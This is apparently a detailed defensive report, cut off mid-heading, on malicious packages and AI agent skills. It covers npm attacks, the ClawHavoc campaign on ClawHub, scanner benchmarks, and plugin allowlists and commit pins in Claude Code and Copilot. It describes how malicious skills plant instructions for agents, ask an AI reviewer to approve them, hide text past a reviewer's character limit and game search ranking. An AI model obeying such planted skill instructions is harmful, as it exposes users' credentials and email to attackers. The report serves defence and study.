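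Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks it would be hard to take away instant publishing now that programmers are used to it. A maintainer who fixes a small library and wants to use the new version in another project would have to wait, perhaps several times if the libraries depend on one another. Urgent fixes would still need a way around the queue. Paterson suggests faster human review, which companies would pay for when the urgency is commercial. Until a public registry tries a queue, a company can get much of the protection from a strict cooldown in its internal registry.

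### Malicious code that outlasts the wait

The event-stream attack of 2018 would have passed any cooldown in common use. The volunteer who had taken over the package added a dependency called flatmap-stream in September. A malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared on 5 October, and npm removed it on 26 November, more than seven weeks later. The attacker had encrypted the harmful code so that it worked only inside one bitcoin wallet application. Other programs behaved normally, except that some displayed a warning because the malicious code called an outdated function. A programmer discovered the attack by tracing that warning to its source. A reviewer might have questioned why a popular package needed a little-known one, but would have had trouble seeing what the encrypted code did.

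The attacker behind the xz Utils backdoor was even more patient. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, for more than two years and became a maintainer, then released a version with a hidden backdoor on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported it on 29 March after investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He had the new version early because he was running a development release of Debian, a Linux distribution. If everyone waited before installing new versions, discoveries like this would come later.

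xz also tests Paterson's proposal, which takes Debian's queue as a model. New packages there normally wait between two and ten days before they move into Debian's testing version. The backdoored xz got through that wait. It did not reach the stable version, which takes new software much more slowly. A company that rebuilt xz from the public repository would have been safe from this backdoor, because the script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the repository.

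Less sophisticated malware can last even longer if few people look at it. ITPro's *Hackers are using these malicious npm packages to target developers* reports that ten password-stealing packages stayed on npm for about four months and had more than 9,900 downloads. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) describes the much longer MALFEX campaign, in which eight packages, apparently the work of one person, infect Windows machines with remote-control programs and password stealers. The most popular, function-flag, first appeared in July 2024 and accounts for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads, though automated tools make some npm downloads. Three of the eight packages were still available on 7 October 2026.

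The latest version of function-flag was by then 14 months old, so even a year's cooldown would have let it through. Cooldowns are a poor defence against a package that was malicious from the start and that nobody has reported. npm 12 would block function-flag's install script unless the project approved it. A reviewer might have approved it after a quick look, because the script seems only to draw text in a font called Bloody. Choosing that font triggers a hidden routine that downloads a program and runs it in a hidden window. A more careful reviewer would have asked why a package that draws text needs to run anything during installation.

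## ClawHub: an open registry of agent skills

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars, messages and files. Its users install skills from ClawHub, a public registry that opened in January 2026. The agent reads a skill's instructions from a file named SKILL.md. ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills to about 50,000 in three months, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

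The Hacker News (2026) reports that ClawHub at first let anyone publish if they had a GitHub account at least one week old. An attacker with an older account did not have to wait, and the rule did not establish who owned the account.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

On 27 January an account called aslaep123 published a malicious skill that posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a prediction market. Mass uploads began four days later, when seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. This timeline comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. The security company Koi disclosed the attack on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

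Koi (2026) describes one of these skills, youtube-summarize-pro, which offered summaries of videos. Its professional-looking documentation listed a helper program under "Prerequisites". On Windows, users had to download a ZIP file from GitHub and open it with a password, which kept antivirus scanners from looking inside. On a Mac, they had to paste in a terminal command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

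The skill's folder needed to contain only text that led to the malware, not the malware itself. A few other skills carried the harmful code themselves. Two Polymarket tools worked as advertised but gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever the user searched for a market. A weather skill called rankaj sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website.

ClawHub's maintainers removed many of the skills by hand in the first days of February. On 5 February, 60 malicious packages from one account were still available and had been downloaded 14,285 times in total.

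### Reconciling the counts

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub differ widely. Figures come from Koi, Antiy and two research papers: *ClawdPwned*, an audit of the registry, and *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test for skill scanners.

| Source | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 | The 2,857 skills then on ClawHub; 335 came from one campaign |
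| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 | Every package in ClawHub's history, including removed ones |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Koi's running total after ClawHub had grown past 10,700 skills |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 | "Likely malicious" skills among 2,556 |
| Guo and colleagues | 703 | Skills, some recovered after removal, that two researchers confirmed by hand |

Antiy's total is higher than Koi's later one, apparently mainly because Antiy searched the registry's history and found packages that ClawHub had already deleted. Many later accounts give Antiy's figure of 1,184 as the size of ClawHavoc, but it counts all malicious packages, including rankaj and other skills that Koi treated as separate from the campaign. The audit in *ClawdPwned* covered nearly as many skills as Koi's first audit, so its low figure probably reflects a different sample or a stricter test.

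Estimates of the percentage of skills that are malicious are even less stable. Koi's first count was 12% of the registry and its second was under 8%, while Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender's figure of about 17% in the first few weeks. One person with an upload script could change the share by several points in a day. According to Antiy, just two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 malicious packages.

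The number of victims is even less certain. Tencent reports 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. But in March the security company Silverfort showed that anyone could inflate ClawHub's download counts, so figures based on them may be too high.

### The checks ClawHub added

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for users to report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported. This relied on users noticing that something was wrong, but they had little reason to notice Atomic Stealer.

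ClawHub then began sending skills to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files with many antivirus engines. It also introduced ClawScan, an AI agent that reads a skill and checks whether its contents fit its stated purpose. ClawScan rated each skill clean, suspicious or malicious, and ClawHub blocked downloads only of those rated malicious.

Between February and May, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that these checks had not blocked. One, published on 17 May, used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc and passed ClawHub's audit. Another, omnicogg, put a malicious command at the start of a text file and followed it with 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal reported this one as clean.

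A third skill, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. It instructed the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's website and always use the referral links in it. The publisher earned money from the recommendations and could change them at any time without releasing a new version. The skill contained no malware in the usual sense, so an antivirus engine has nothing to match. The harm lies in an ordinary written instruction.

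In June, ClawHub added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that combines fixed rules with a language model. It looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. SkillSpector cannot block a skill. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan receives SkillSpector's findings along with results from VirusTotal and a static analysis, which searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it. ClawScan also uses the skill's origin and moderation history to produce a verdict.

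Each published skill now has a Skill Card that lists its publisher, capabilities, ClawScan findings and origin. OpenClaw says that ClawHub verifies these details rather than just copying the publisher's description.

ClawHub has since changed the checks again. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes an audit page that combines SkillSpector, ClawScan and A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent. Results are Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and the page cautions that a Pass is no guarantee. ClawHub currently rejects skills that contain compiled Python files because A.I.G cannot yet inspect them.

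### Three scanners that rarely agree

In June 2026 OpenClaw published scan results for the latest public versions of 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.71% of them, VirusTotal 7.75% and static analysis 6.57%. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a warning from only one scanner.

| Pair of scanners | Skills that both flagged | Share of the skills that either flagged |
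|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% |
| Static analysis and VirusTotal | 586 | 6.5% |

OpenClaw had expected the results to overlap and attributes the difference to the scanners' different purposes. VirusTotal recognises known malware, static analysis finds risky code, and SkillSpector looks for ways an agent could do harm. A skill that manages a company's servers may deserve a SkillSpector warning because it is powerful, even though it contains no malware.

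SkillSpector and VirusTotal disagreed partly because SkillSpector flagged over six times as many skills. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the two would have agreed on only 16% of the skills flagged by either. It flagged 63% of the skills on VirusTotal's list, compared with 49% of all skills, so a VirusTotal warning made a SkillSpector warning only slightly more likely. Differing totals do not explain the disagreement between static analysis and VirusTotal, which flagged similar numbers of skills but had few in common.

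ClawScan labelled 25,504 of the skills suspicious and 206 malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 (72.8%), and SkillSpector only 14 (6.8%). SkillSpector flagged these skills about a seventh as often as it flagged skills overall. NVIDIA designed SkillSpector to find hidden instructions and risky code, so the scanners' different purposes do not fully explain its low rate.

These figures cannot establish that VirusTotal is good at finding malicious skills or that SkillSpector is bad at it, because ClawScan had the scanners' results when it made its decisions. If ClawScan had simply copied VirusTotal's malware reports, the two would have agreed on most of the malicious skills, however often VirusTotal was wrong. If ClawScan had instead discounted SkillSpector's warnings because there were so many, SkillSpector would appear inaccurate even when it was right.

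OpenClaw argues that the scanners' disagreements show the need for an AI judge like ClawScan. The disagreements do show that somebody has to decide between the scanners, but not that ClawScan decides correctly. Testing this would require people to label a sample of skills without seeing any scanner's output, then compare their labels with ClawScan's.

### MalSkillBench: testing scanners on known attacks

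Guo and colleagues tested scanners against skills whose labels did not come from the scanners. Their benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 are real attacks from ClawHub, 27 come from the test files of existing scanners, and a language model wrote the other 3,214.

The team generated those 3,214 because the real attacks were so alike. About 86% of the 703 used a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of them. A scanner that recognised only fake prerequisites would have scored well while missing almost all other attacks.

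The model generated each attack by adding a particular kind of harm, such as stealing passwords, to a particular place in a harmless skill. The team then ran the skill with a real coding agent in an isolated environment and recorded the files it opened, the programs it started and the network connections it made. A second model judged whether the attack had worked. If the attack had failed, the first model received the evidence and tried again, up to three times.

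Attacks in a skill's code succeeded in 94.5% of cases, attacks that combined code with written instructions in 91.9%, and attacks that relied on instructions alone in 75.8%. The last figure overstates how often the attacks would fool an agent, because the team also counted cases in which the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused to follow it. Counting those cases is reasonable for a test of scanners, which should flag such a skill either way.

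The table shows four of the scanners. A.I.G is the Tencent scanner that ClawHub now uses.

| Scanner | Caught in the whole benchmark | Caught among the 703 real attacks | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| A.I.G | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

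VirusTotal did well on the real attacks because most of them delivered known malware. It caught 99.3% of the attacks that did so, but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials by other means. These results support part of OpenClaw's explanation for the disagreement between scanners. They also mean that VirusTotal could quickly become less useful to ClawHub if attackers stopped reusing the same programs.

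A version of Sentry's scanner that uses a language model had the best overall score. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless ones (937). A.I.G missed few attacks in code but a quarter of those in written instructions, and it found only 36% of the skills that told an agent to slip biased or false content into its answers. Harmless skills also tell an agent what role to play and what to write, so a scanner has to determine whether those instructions serve the user.

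Tools made for other purposes did worse. Guo and colleagues tested five scanners for ordinary packages and six defences against malicious prompts. Each either missed most of the attacks or flagged most of the harmless skills.

The false alarm figures may include some correct alarms. The team used ClawHub's most downloaded skills as its harmless examples and assumed they were safe because they had passed ClawHub's checks, but some may have been malicious. The benchmark leaves out SkillSpector and ClawScan, so neither has had an independent test of this kind.

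Twelve of the 703 real skills tried to take over the agent itself. One, project-init, added a hook to Claude Code's settings so that every later session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

### Getting a bad skill admitted, ranked and chosen

A malicious skill has to pass the registry's checks, appear in search results and get an agent to select it. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested all three stages in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, using 100 popular ClawHub skills and changing only the text of SKILL.md.

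For the first stage, the researchers built their own copy of ClawHub's checks to avoid uploading anything harmful. They took 47 skills that passed every check and made two versions of each with malicious instructions added. An email skill, for example, might tell the agent to obey any message from a certain sender. The checks flagged all 94 versions as at least suspicious, but ClawHub blocked only skills rated malicious, and about 32% of the versions did not get that rating. The researchers then tried to hide the instructions.

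| How the instruction appeared | Skills that avoided a malicious verdict |
|---|---|
| In plain words | About 32% |
| With a message asking the AI reviewer to approve the skill | 36.5% |
| As steps in a checklist for finishing the task | 66.3% |
| In harmless-sounding words | 73.9% |
| After the first 10,000 characters | 100% |

The last method worked because the AI reviewer received only the first 10,000 characters of a long file. The padding in omnicogg exploited a similar limit. A registry can fix this problem by reviewing the whole file in pieces. ClawHub has since changed its checks, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

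The second stage was search. ClawHub's search converts the user's query and each skill's text into lists of numbers and compares them, so that texts with similar meanings score highly. The team used a small language model to find about 20 extra words or word fragments that raised a skill's score for a query such as "travel". The added text read like nonsense; one example began "Translate Travel Navigator Language Skills Quiz". With one of OpenAI's text models, the altered skill outscored the original in 86% of cases, reached the top three in 56% and reached the top ten in 80%. The top-three figure is more impressive than the top-ten figure because each skill competed with only about 20 others, so around half would have reached the top ten by chance.

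ClawHub also takes popularity into account. The team modelled its ranking as

`score = word match + similarity in meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)`

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in downloads adds about the same amount, so a very popular skill has only a modest advantage. Altered skills with an average number of downloads beat the baseline in 74% of cases. In a separate test on ClawHub's newest skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94% of the time at launch and 40% an hour later, after the real skills had gained some users.

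Silverfort's researchers used a simpler attack, on the download counter. They published a skill that claimed to connect to Outlook, then sent ClawHub fake download requests that raised the skill to first place. According to Tencent, OpenClaw's agent preferred skills with many downloads when it chose for itself, so it could install the top result without human involvement. OpenClaw's *CLI* now describes popularity as a small factor in the ranking.

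For the third stage, Saha and colleagues gave an agent two copies of a skill, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. The sentence claimed, for example, that the skill was more capable, more secure or more actively maintained. Across four language models, the agent chose the copy with the extra claim in 77.6% of trials, compared with 50% for an even choice. Real skills differ in more than one sentence, so the effect in practice may be smaller. Still, such claims are easy to make, and the agent had no evidence for them.

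### What ClawHub verifies about a publisher

ClawHub now ties each skill to an owner. A skill called tide-tables, published by an owner called harbour, would have the address clawhub.ai/harbour/tide-tables. OpenClaw says the server checks that whoever uploads a release is allowed to publish as that owner. Plugin names follow the same pattern as npm's scoped packages, so only the owner openclaw may publish a plugin whose name begins with `@openclaw/`.

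ClawHub's documentation already contained the plugin rule in May, but ClawHub had evidently not enforced it for every listing. *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a short machine-written news item from DoNews, reports that Manifold Security found 23 listings that outsiders had published under the names `@openclaw/` or `@clawhub/`. Nobody found malicious code in them. ClawHub tightened the rule on 17 June and had removed the listings by 19 June. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) covers the same problem.

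The owner check prevents a stranger from publishing as harbour, but it does not establish who harbour is. A company that finds someone else using its name can ask ClawHub's staff to intervene. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists the evidence they accept, including control of a web domain, a GitHub organisation or a matching npm scope. ClawHub asks for this proof when there is a dispute, whereas Microsoft checks a domain before it gives a VS Code publisher a badge. ClawHub has a separate page for official entries, but new organisations are not official by default.

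As of July 2026, ClawHub offered trusted publishing only for plugins. An automated workflow that published a skill needed a stored ClawHub token, which a thief could use like a stolen npm token. A plugin's maintainer could register a GitHub repository and workflow for trusted publishing after publishing the first version another way, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. Trusted publishing then worked only when someone started the workflow by hand, and releases triggered automatically by a new version tag still needed a token.

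A Skill Card is therefore weaker evidence of origin than npm's provenance. It contains what ClawHub has recorded about a skill's source, but skills have no trusted publishing, so no build service has attested to the upload. If a thief published a skill with harbour's token, the card would presumably name harbour as the publisher.

### New accounts or stolen ones

No documented attack on ClawHub clearly used a trusted author's stolen account. Tencent says ClawHavoc came from 12 "compromised" publisher accounts, but Antiy, which identified the 12, says the attackers registered as developers themselves. Antiy's explanation is more convincing because ClawHub was only weeks old, so no publisher had built up much of a reputation there, and the two largest accounts uploaded hundreds of malicious packages.

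Attackers can also build a reputation before they use it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign discovered by the security company Zenity Labs, in which attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the campaign to July 2026 and point out that such attackers benefit because a user typically approves a skill once and the approval persists. The publisher's account was the same before and after the change, so a check on the publisher would have found nothing unusual.

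The closest case to an author's account being stolen happened outside ClawHub. In November, AIR Security reported an attacker who had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills since July. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), 487 public repositories still contained the malware. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to them. One of the malicious skills was still listed on another catalogue, skills.sh, where it had passed three separate security audits.

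## Company-approved plugin catalogues in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot

ClawHub lets anyone publish skills and then tries to filter out the bad ones. A company can instead choose a few catalogues and stop its employees installing plugins from anywhere else. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a setting for this called `strictKnownMarketplaces`. In June 2026 GitHub introduced a setting with the same name for Copilot, its coding assistant.

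### How a Claude Code marketplace works

A Claude Code marketplace is usually a git repository that contains a file named `marketplace.json`. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* describes the format. The file gives the marketplace's name and owner and lists each plugin with the source Claude Code gets it from. The source can be a folder in the same repository, another repository, an npm package, a zip file on a web server, or a command that Claude Code runs on the user's machine to produce the plugin.

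Anyone who can create a repository can run a marketplace. Users add the marketplace once, then install plugins from it by name. Claude Code downloads most plugins directly from their authors' repositories rather than from a registry that could check the publisher first. An author can release a new version just by pushing a commit.

If a plugin's source is a git repository, the catalogue entry can name a branch, a tag or an exact commit, and this choice determines who can change what users receive.

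| What the entry names | What a new user receives | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the repository | The newest commit on the default branch | Anyone who can push to that branch |
| A branch | The newest commit on that branch | Anyone who can push to that branch |
| A tag | The commit that the tag marks | Anyone who can move the tag |
| A commit | That commit | Only someone who can edit the catalogue |

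If an entry names both a tag and a commit, Claude Code uses the commit.

### What a plugin can run

Anthropic warns that plugins and marketplaces can "execute arbitrary code on your machine with your user privileges". A plugin can contain skills, hooks, background monitors and programs for the agent to call. It can also start MCP servers on the user's machine or connect to remote ones. These servers give the agent access to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

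Hooks are the most direct danger because Claude Code runs them automatically, for example at the start of a session, so a malicious hook would work even if the language model refused every suspicious instruction. A skill's text can also include shell commands that Claude Code runs unless an administrator has turned this off.

Claude Code can show the user which hooks, skills and servers a plugin adds before installing it. But for a plugin from a company's own marketplace, it may show only a notice that it will discover the components during installation, according to Anthropic. Kapner (2026) points out in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that the user is trusting both the developer and the developer's whole release process.

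### How the allowlist works

Administrators can restrict which plugin marketplaces Claude Code users add by putting `strictKnownMarketplaces` in managed settings, which users and projects cannot override. Users can then add only the marketplaces on the setting's list, and an empty list blocks them from adding any, including Anthropic's. Without the setting, users can add any marketplace.

Claude Code checks the list when a user adds a marketplace and whenever it refreshes the marketplace or installs or updates a plugin from it, including during automatic updates. The check happens before any download, so nothing from a forbidden marketplace reaches the disk.

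If a user added a marketplace before the company introduced the list, Claude Code stops fetching from it. Plugins the user already has from that marketplace stay installed but no longer receive security fixes. An administrator can turn off a particular plugin by setting it to `false` under `enabledPlugins` in the managed settings.

Most entries have to match exactly. If the list contains the repository `shipping/approved-plugins`, a user who names the `main` branch when adding that repository is blocked, even if `main` is the default branch. An address ending in `.git` does not match the same address without it. These mismatches are a nuisance but fairly safe, because the user sees an error and can report it.

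An administrator can avoid them with a broader entry, such as `shipping/*` for every repository the company owns on GitHub, or a pattern that covers an internal git server. But then any employee who can create a repository there can also create an approved marketplace.

Claude Code versions before 2.1.223 treat `shipping/*` as matching no repository, so they block repositories the pattern was meant to allow. Versions before 2.1.232 ignore `allowedMarketplaces`, a newer name for the same setting, so an administrator who used only the new name would leave machines running those versions unrestricted.

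The allowlist compares marketplaces by address instead of name, so it also stops an attacker from replacing a company's marketplace with another of the same name. Anthropic says a user can have only one marketplace under each name, and that adding another with the same name replaces it. Without the allowlist, if a shipping company called its marketplace `shipping-tools`, an attacker could give their own marketplace that name and persuade an employee to add it. The next time the employee followed the company's instructions for installing a plugin, it would come from the attacker's marketplace.

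### The same setting in Copilot

GitHub released its version on 25 June 2026 as a public preview for Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code. According to GitHub, Copilot automatically applies the list to everyone licensed through the company's Copilot Business or Enterprise account. A project can turn on plugins by default, but it cannot enable a plugin the company has blocked or bypass a marketplace restriction. The matching rules described above are Claude Code's.

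Copilot fetches the policy when the user signs in, so an employee who signed in with a personal account would presumably not receive it, even on a company laptop.

Claude Code can read its policy from the device instead, but remote sessions of Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, run on Anthropic's virtual machines, where there is no device policy to read. For these sessions, a company can enter the list in Anthropic's admin console. Anthropic's website then checks the list whenever someone adds a marketplace from a git repository through the site.

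### A compromised author, with and without a pin

Suppose the maintainer of tide-tables also publishes a Claude Code plugin from the repository harbour/tide-plugin, and the shipping company wants to use it. The company allows only its own marketplace:

`"strictKnownMarketplaces": [{ "source": "github", "repo": "shipping/approved-plugins" }]`

This line permits the marketplace but does not add it to anyone's machine. For that, the administrator uses another setting, `extraKnownMarketplaces`, and turns on automatic updates there, which are off by default for a company's own marketplace. An employee reviews the plugin and pins it to the reviewed commit in the company's catalogue:

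```json
{
  "name": "tide-plugin",
  "source": {
    "source": "github",
    "repo": "harbour/tide-plugin",
    "sha": "3f9c1e7a52d84b06c9e1f7a3d5b2846e0c7f19ad"
  }
}
```

An attacker then takes over the maintainer's GitHub account and pushes a commit to `main` with a hook that steals passwords. The shipping company's employees do not receive it, because automatic updates and new installations both use the commit listed in the catalogue, which has not changed. The attacker cannot put different files under that commit's ID, because git calculates the ID from the contents. They could delete the repository, which would make new installations fail, but employees who already have the plugin would keep their copies.

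The danger returns when someone at the company updates the pin. A reviewer who compares the old and new commits will probably notice a new hook, but a harmful sentence in a skill's instructions may be harder to spot. If nobody reads the changes, the pin works only as a cooldown that lasts until someone happens to update the catalogue.

Now suppose the entry says `"ref": "main"` and names no commit, and the plugin does not declare a version number:

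- **09:00.** The attacker pushes the malicious commit to `main`.
- **09:10.** An employee starts Claude Code. It checks the company's marketplace against the allowlist, finds a match, and looks for updates in the background. Because `main` now points to a different commit, it downloads the new files.
- **09:15.** The open session still uses the old version. The employee sees a message that the plugin has changed and ignores it.
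- **14:00.** The employee starts another session. Claude Code loads the new version, and the hook runs with the employee's permissions.

The allowlist worked correctly throughout the attack because the marketplace was the company's own. The catalogue did not change, so its history would show no sign of the attack.

### Why a version number is not a pin

If a plugin declares a version number, Claude Code updates an installed copy only when that number changes. This gives little protection against a compromised author, who can raise the number. The company could set its own number in the catalogue, but if the plugin's file also has one, Claude Code uses the file's number without a warning. A first-time install gets the newest commit on the branch regardless of the number.

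Version numbers can also interfere with the clean-up. Suppose a new employee installed tide-plugin during the attack, and the attacker had left its version number at 1.0.0. The company then pins the catalogue to an earlier, clean commit, also numbered 1.0.0. Because the version numbers match, Claude Code skips the update, and the malicious copy stays until someone removes it.

### Protecting the catalogue

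Pinning a plugin transfers control over its updates from the plugin's author to the people who can edit the company's catalogue. Anyone who can push to `shipping/approved-plugins` can point an entry at a malicious commit, and automatic updates will deliver it. Users' machines cannot prevent this by pinning the catalogue itself, because Claude Code lets them follow a marketplace's branch or tag but not a fixed commit. The company must therefore require a second person to approve every change to the catalogue, including any change to the branch or tag that employees' machines follow.

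The company can also copy the plugin's files into its own repository. The copy takes more work to keep up to date, but installations no longer depend on the author's repository, and every change to the plugin appears in the company's history. The company can similarly host the plugin as a zip file on its own server. The catalogue can list the file's hash, and Claude Code rejects a download whose hash does not match.

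Companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can distribute a marketplace through their organisation settings, but stricter rules apply to marketplaces distributed this way. The marketplace repository cannot be public, and its entries cannot use npm packages, zip files or commands as sources. Anthropic also rejects any plugin with a top-level `bin` folder. Claude Code makes programs in that folder available to the agent's shell while the plugin is on.

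### What the allowlist does not control

The allowlist applies to marketplaces, so it does not restrict most other ways that instructions and code can reach an agent. The table lists Claude Code's controls for these routes.

| What reaches the agent | Does the allowlist stop it? | What else can |
|---|---|---|
| A whole plugin that someone copies into a skills folder | Yes, unless the list makes an exception | `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` |
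| A single skill in a user's or project's skills folder | No | `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` |
| A plugin that a user loads for one session with a command-line option | No | `disableSideloadFlags` |
| A command that an approved catalogue uses as a plugin source | No | `disableCommandPluginSources` |
| npm packages that a plugin needs | No | An internal npm registry |
| A remote service that a plugin calls through MCP | No | `allowedMcpServers`, which limits the servers but not their answers |

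Hand-copied skills are probably the easiest to overlook. An employee could copy a skill from ClawHub into the right folder, or clone a project that already contains one. `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` makes Claude Code ignore skills in those folders, but no plugin setting can stop someone from pasting the same instructions into a conversation.

Claude Code also downloads every plugin that a user has turned on in their account on Anthropic's website. An administrator can stop this with a separate setting, `syncClaudeAiPlugins`.

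A commit pin covers the plugin's own files but not everything the plugin downloads. When Claude Code installs a plugin, it also installs the npm packages that the plugin depends on. Unless the versions of those packages are also fixed, two employees who install the same commit a week apart could receive different releases. An internal registry with a cooldown helps only if npm on the employee's machine uses it.

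Plugins can also fetch software after installation. One of Anthropic's official plugins, which checks the agent's code for security flaws, tries to install a software development kit and falls back to a simpler check if that fails. This is ordinary behaviour, but it means that someone who reviews only the plugin's repository will not have read all the code it runs.

Remote services are harder to review because their operators can change them without changing the plugin. `allowedMcpServers` lets a company list the servers that Claude Code may connect to, including those that come with plugins, but an approved server can later return something harmful. The ClawHub skill money-radar relied on a similar weakness with its remote product list.

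A company can be stricter about hooks. With `allowManagedHooksOnly`, Claude Code ignores hooks from ordinary plugins but runs those from plugins the company has switched on for everyone. A company could therefore let employees choose freely from a large marketplace without letting every plugin in it run commands automatically.

### What official marketplaces promise

Anthropic chooses which plugins to include in its official marketplace. Its community marketplace accepts outside plugins that pass automated validation and safety screening. Each community plugin is pinned to a commit, so an author's new commit does not reach users until the catalogue changes.

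Software screens the plugins in the community marketplace, but this screening is not an endorsement. Anthropic's guide for experienced users says that community plugins are "not reviewed or sanctioned by Anthropic", which presumably means that no person at the company has approved them. Anthropic also tells users that it does not control what plugins contain and cannot verify that they work as intended.

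Kapner wrote in August 2026 that the plugin ecosystem had no central vetting, code signing or sandboxing. The claim about vetting is too strong for Anthropic's own marketplaces, but it is accurate for the many others, which anyone can host.

Anthropic's submission portal checks the publisher's GitHub access to the code before accepting a plugin and again before publishing it. The portal also refuses a submission if another organisation has already submitted the same folder of the same repository. These checks make it harder for a stranger to submit someone else's plugin, but someone who has stolen the maintainer's GitHub account could pass them.

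Anthropic also reserves the names of its marketplaces and blocks imitations such as `official-claude-plugins`. Claude Code checks the reserved names each time it loads a marketplace, so an existing third-party marketplace stops working if Anthropic later reserves its name.

### Evidence that the controls work

GitHub's announcement describes the allowlist as "removing the risk of users installing untrusted plugins", but gives no figures. This claim is overstated, because a company can approve a harmful plugin, and an approved plugin can become harmful later. Anthropic's documentation explains how the controls behave but gives no data on how many attacks they prevent.

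Past attacks offer some indirect evidence. A company that allowed only its own catalogue would have kept out the ClawHavoc skills, unless an employee had copied one by hand or a reviewer had approved it. Commit pins would have helped against the campaign Zenity Labs found, in which attackers added malicious code to skills people already used. In practice, a company's protection depends largely on its reviewers, and the scanners' poor record on ClawHub suggests reviewers cannot leave the review to software.

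## Adapting publisher verification and internal registries to skills

A company with its own plugin catalogue still has to decide what to put in it, and could borrow several defences from package registries. A case from September 2025 is a test of those defences because the malicious software was an npm package that served as a tool for AI agents.

### An email tool with one extra line

The package, postmark-mcp, was an MCP server that let an agent send email through the delivery service Postmark. A developer with the username phanpak had copied the code from Postmark's GitHub repository and uploaded it to npm under the same name on 15 September, according to The Hacker News (2025). Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to phan@giftshop.club.

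The security company Koi noticed the change and wrote to the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. Copies already installed kept forwarding email. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

Koi describes a developer who used his real name, had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects and won people's trust with 15 good versions. But according to The Hacker News' dates, he released all 15 within about two days. The forwarding address resembles his username, so his account is unlikely to have been stolen.

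Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of them were in use. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Some were probably automated, and one user may have downloaded several versions, so the number of victims could be much smaller.

### How skills differ from packages

Most skills contain no code. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 unique skills from ClawHub, two other catalogues (Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory) and GitHub. On ClawHub, 44% of skills included a script, compared with 12 to 16% in the other three sources. Skills without scripts work entirely through their instructions to the agent. A program can usually separate its instructions from the data it processes, but Li and colleagues point out that a skill file is all instructions,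 so an agent has no structural way to tell a legitimate instruction from a planted one.

A skill that relies on outside content, such as money-radar on ClawHub, can also change after someone has approved it. The operator of a remote tool can change the whole program without publishing a release.

Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran working ransomware through a skill. After one approval, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

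The format lets a skill declare permissions but does not require the skill to keep to them. By contrast, each of ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI shut down in 2024, had a reviewed list of the operations it could perform, and its code ran on the provider's servers. What a skill can do depends on the product that loads it. According to Li and colleagues, the same skill can run in a sandbox through Anthropic's API and with the user's full permissions in Claude Code. A company that has tested a skill in one product therefore cannot assume it is safe in another.

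Finally, an agent may choose a skill itself, in which case nobody looks at the publisher's name before installation.

### Verified names and the MCP Registry

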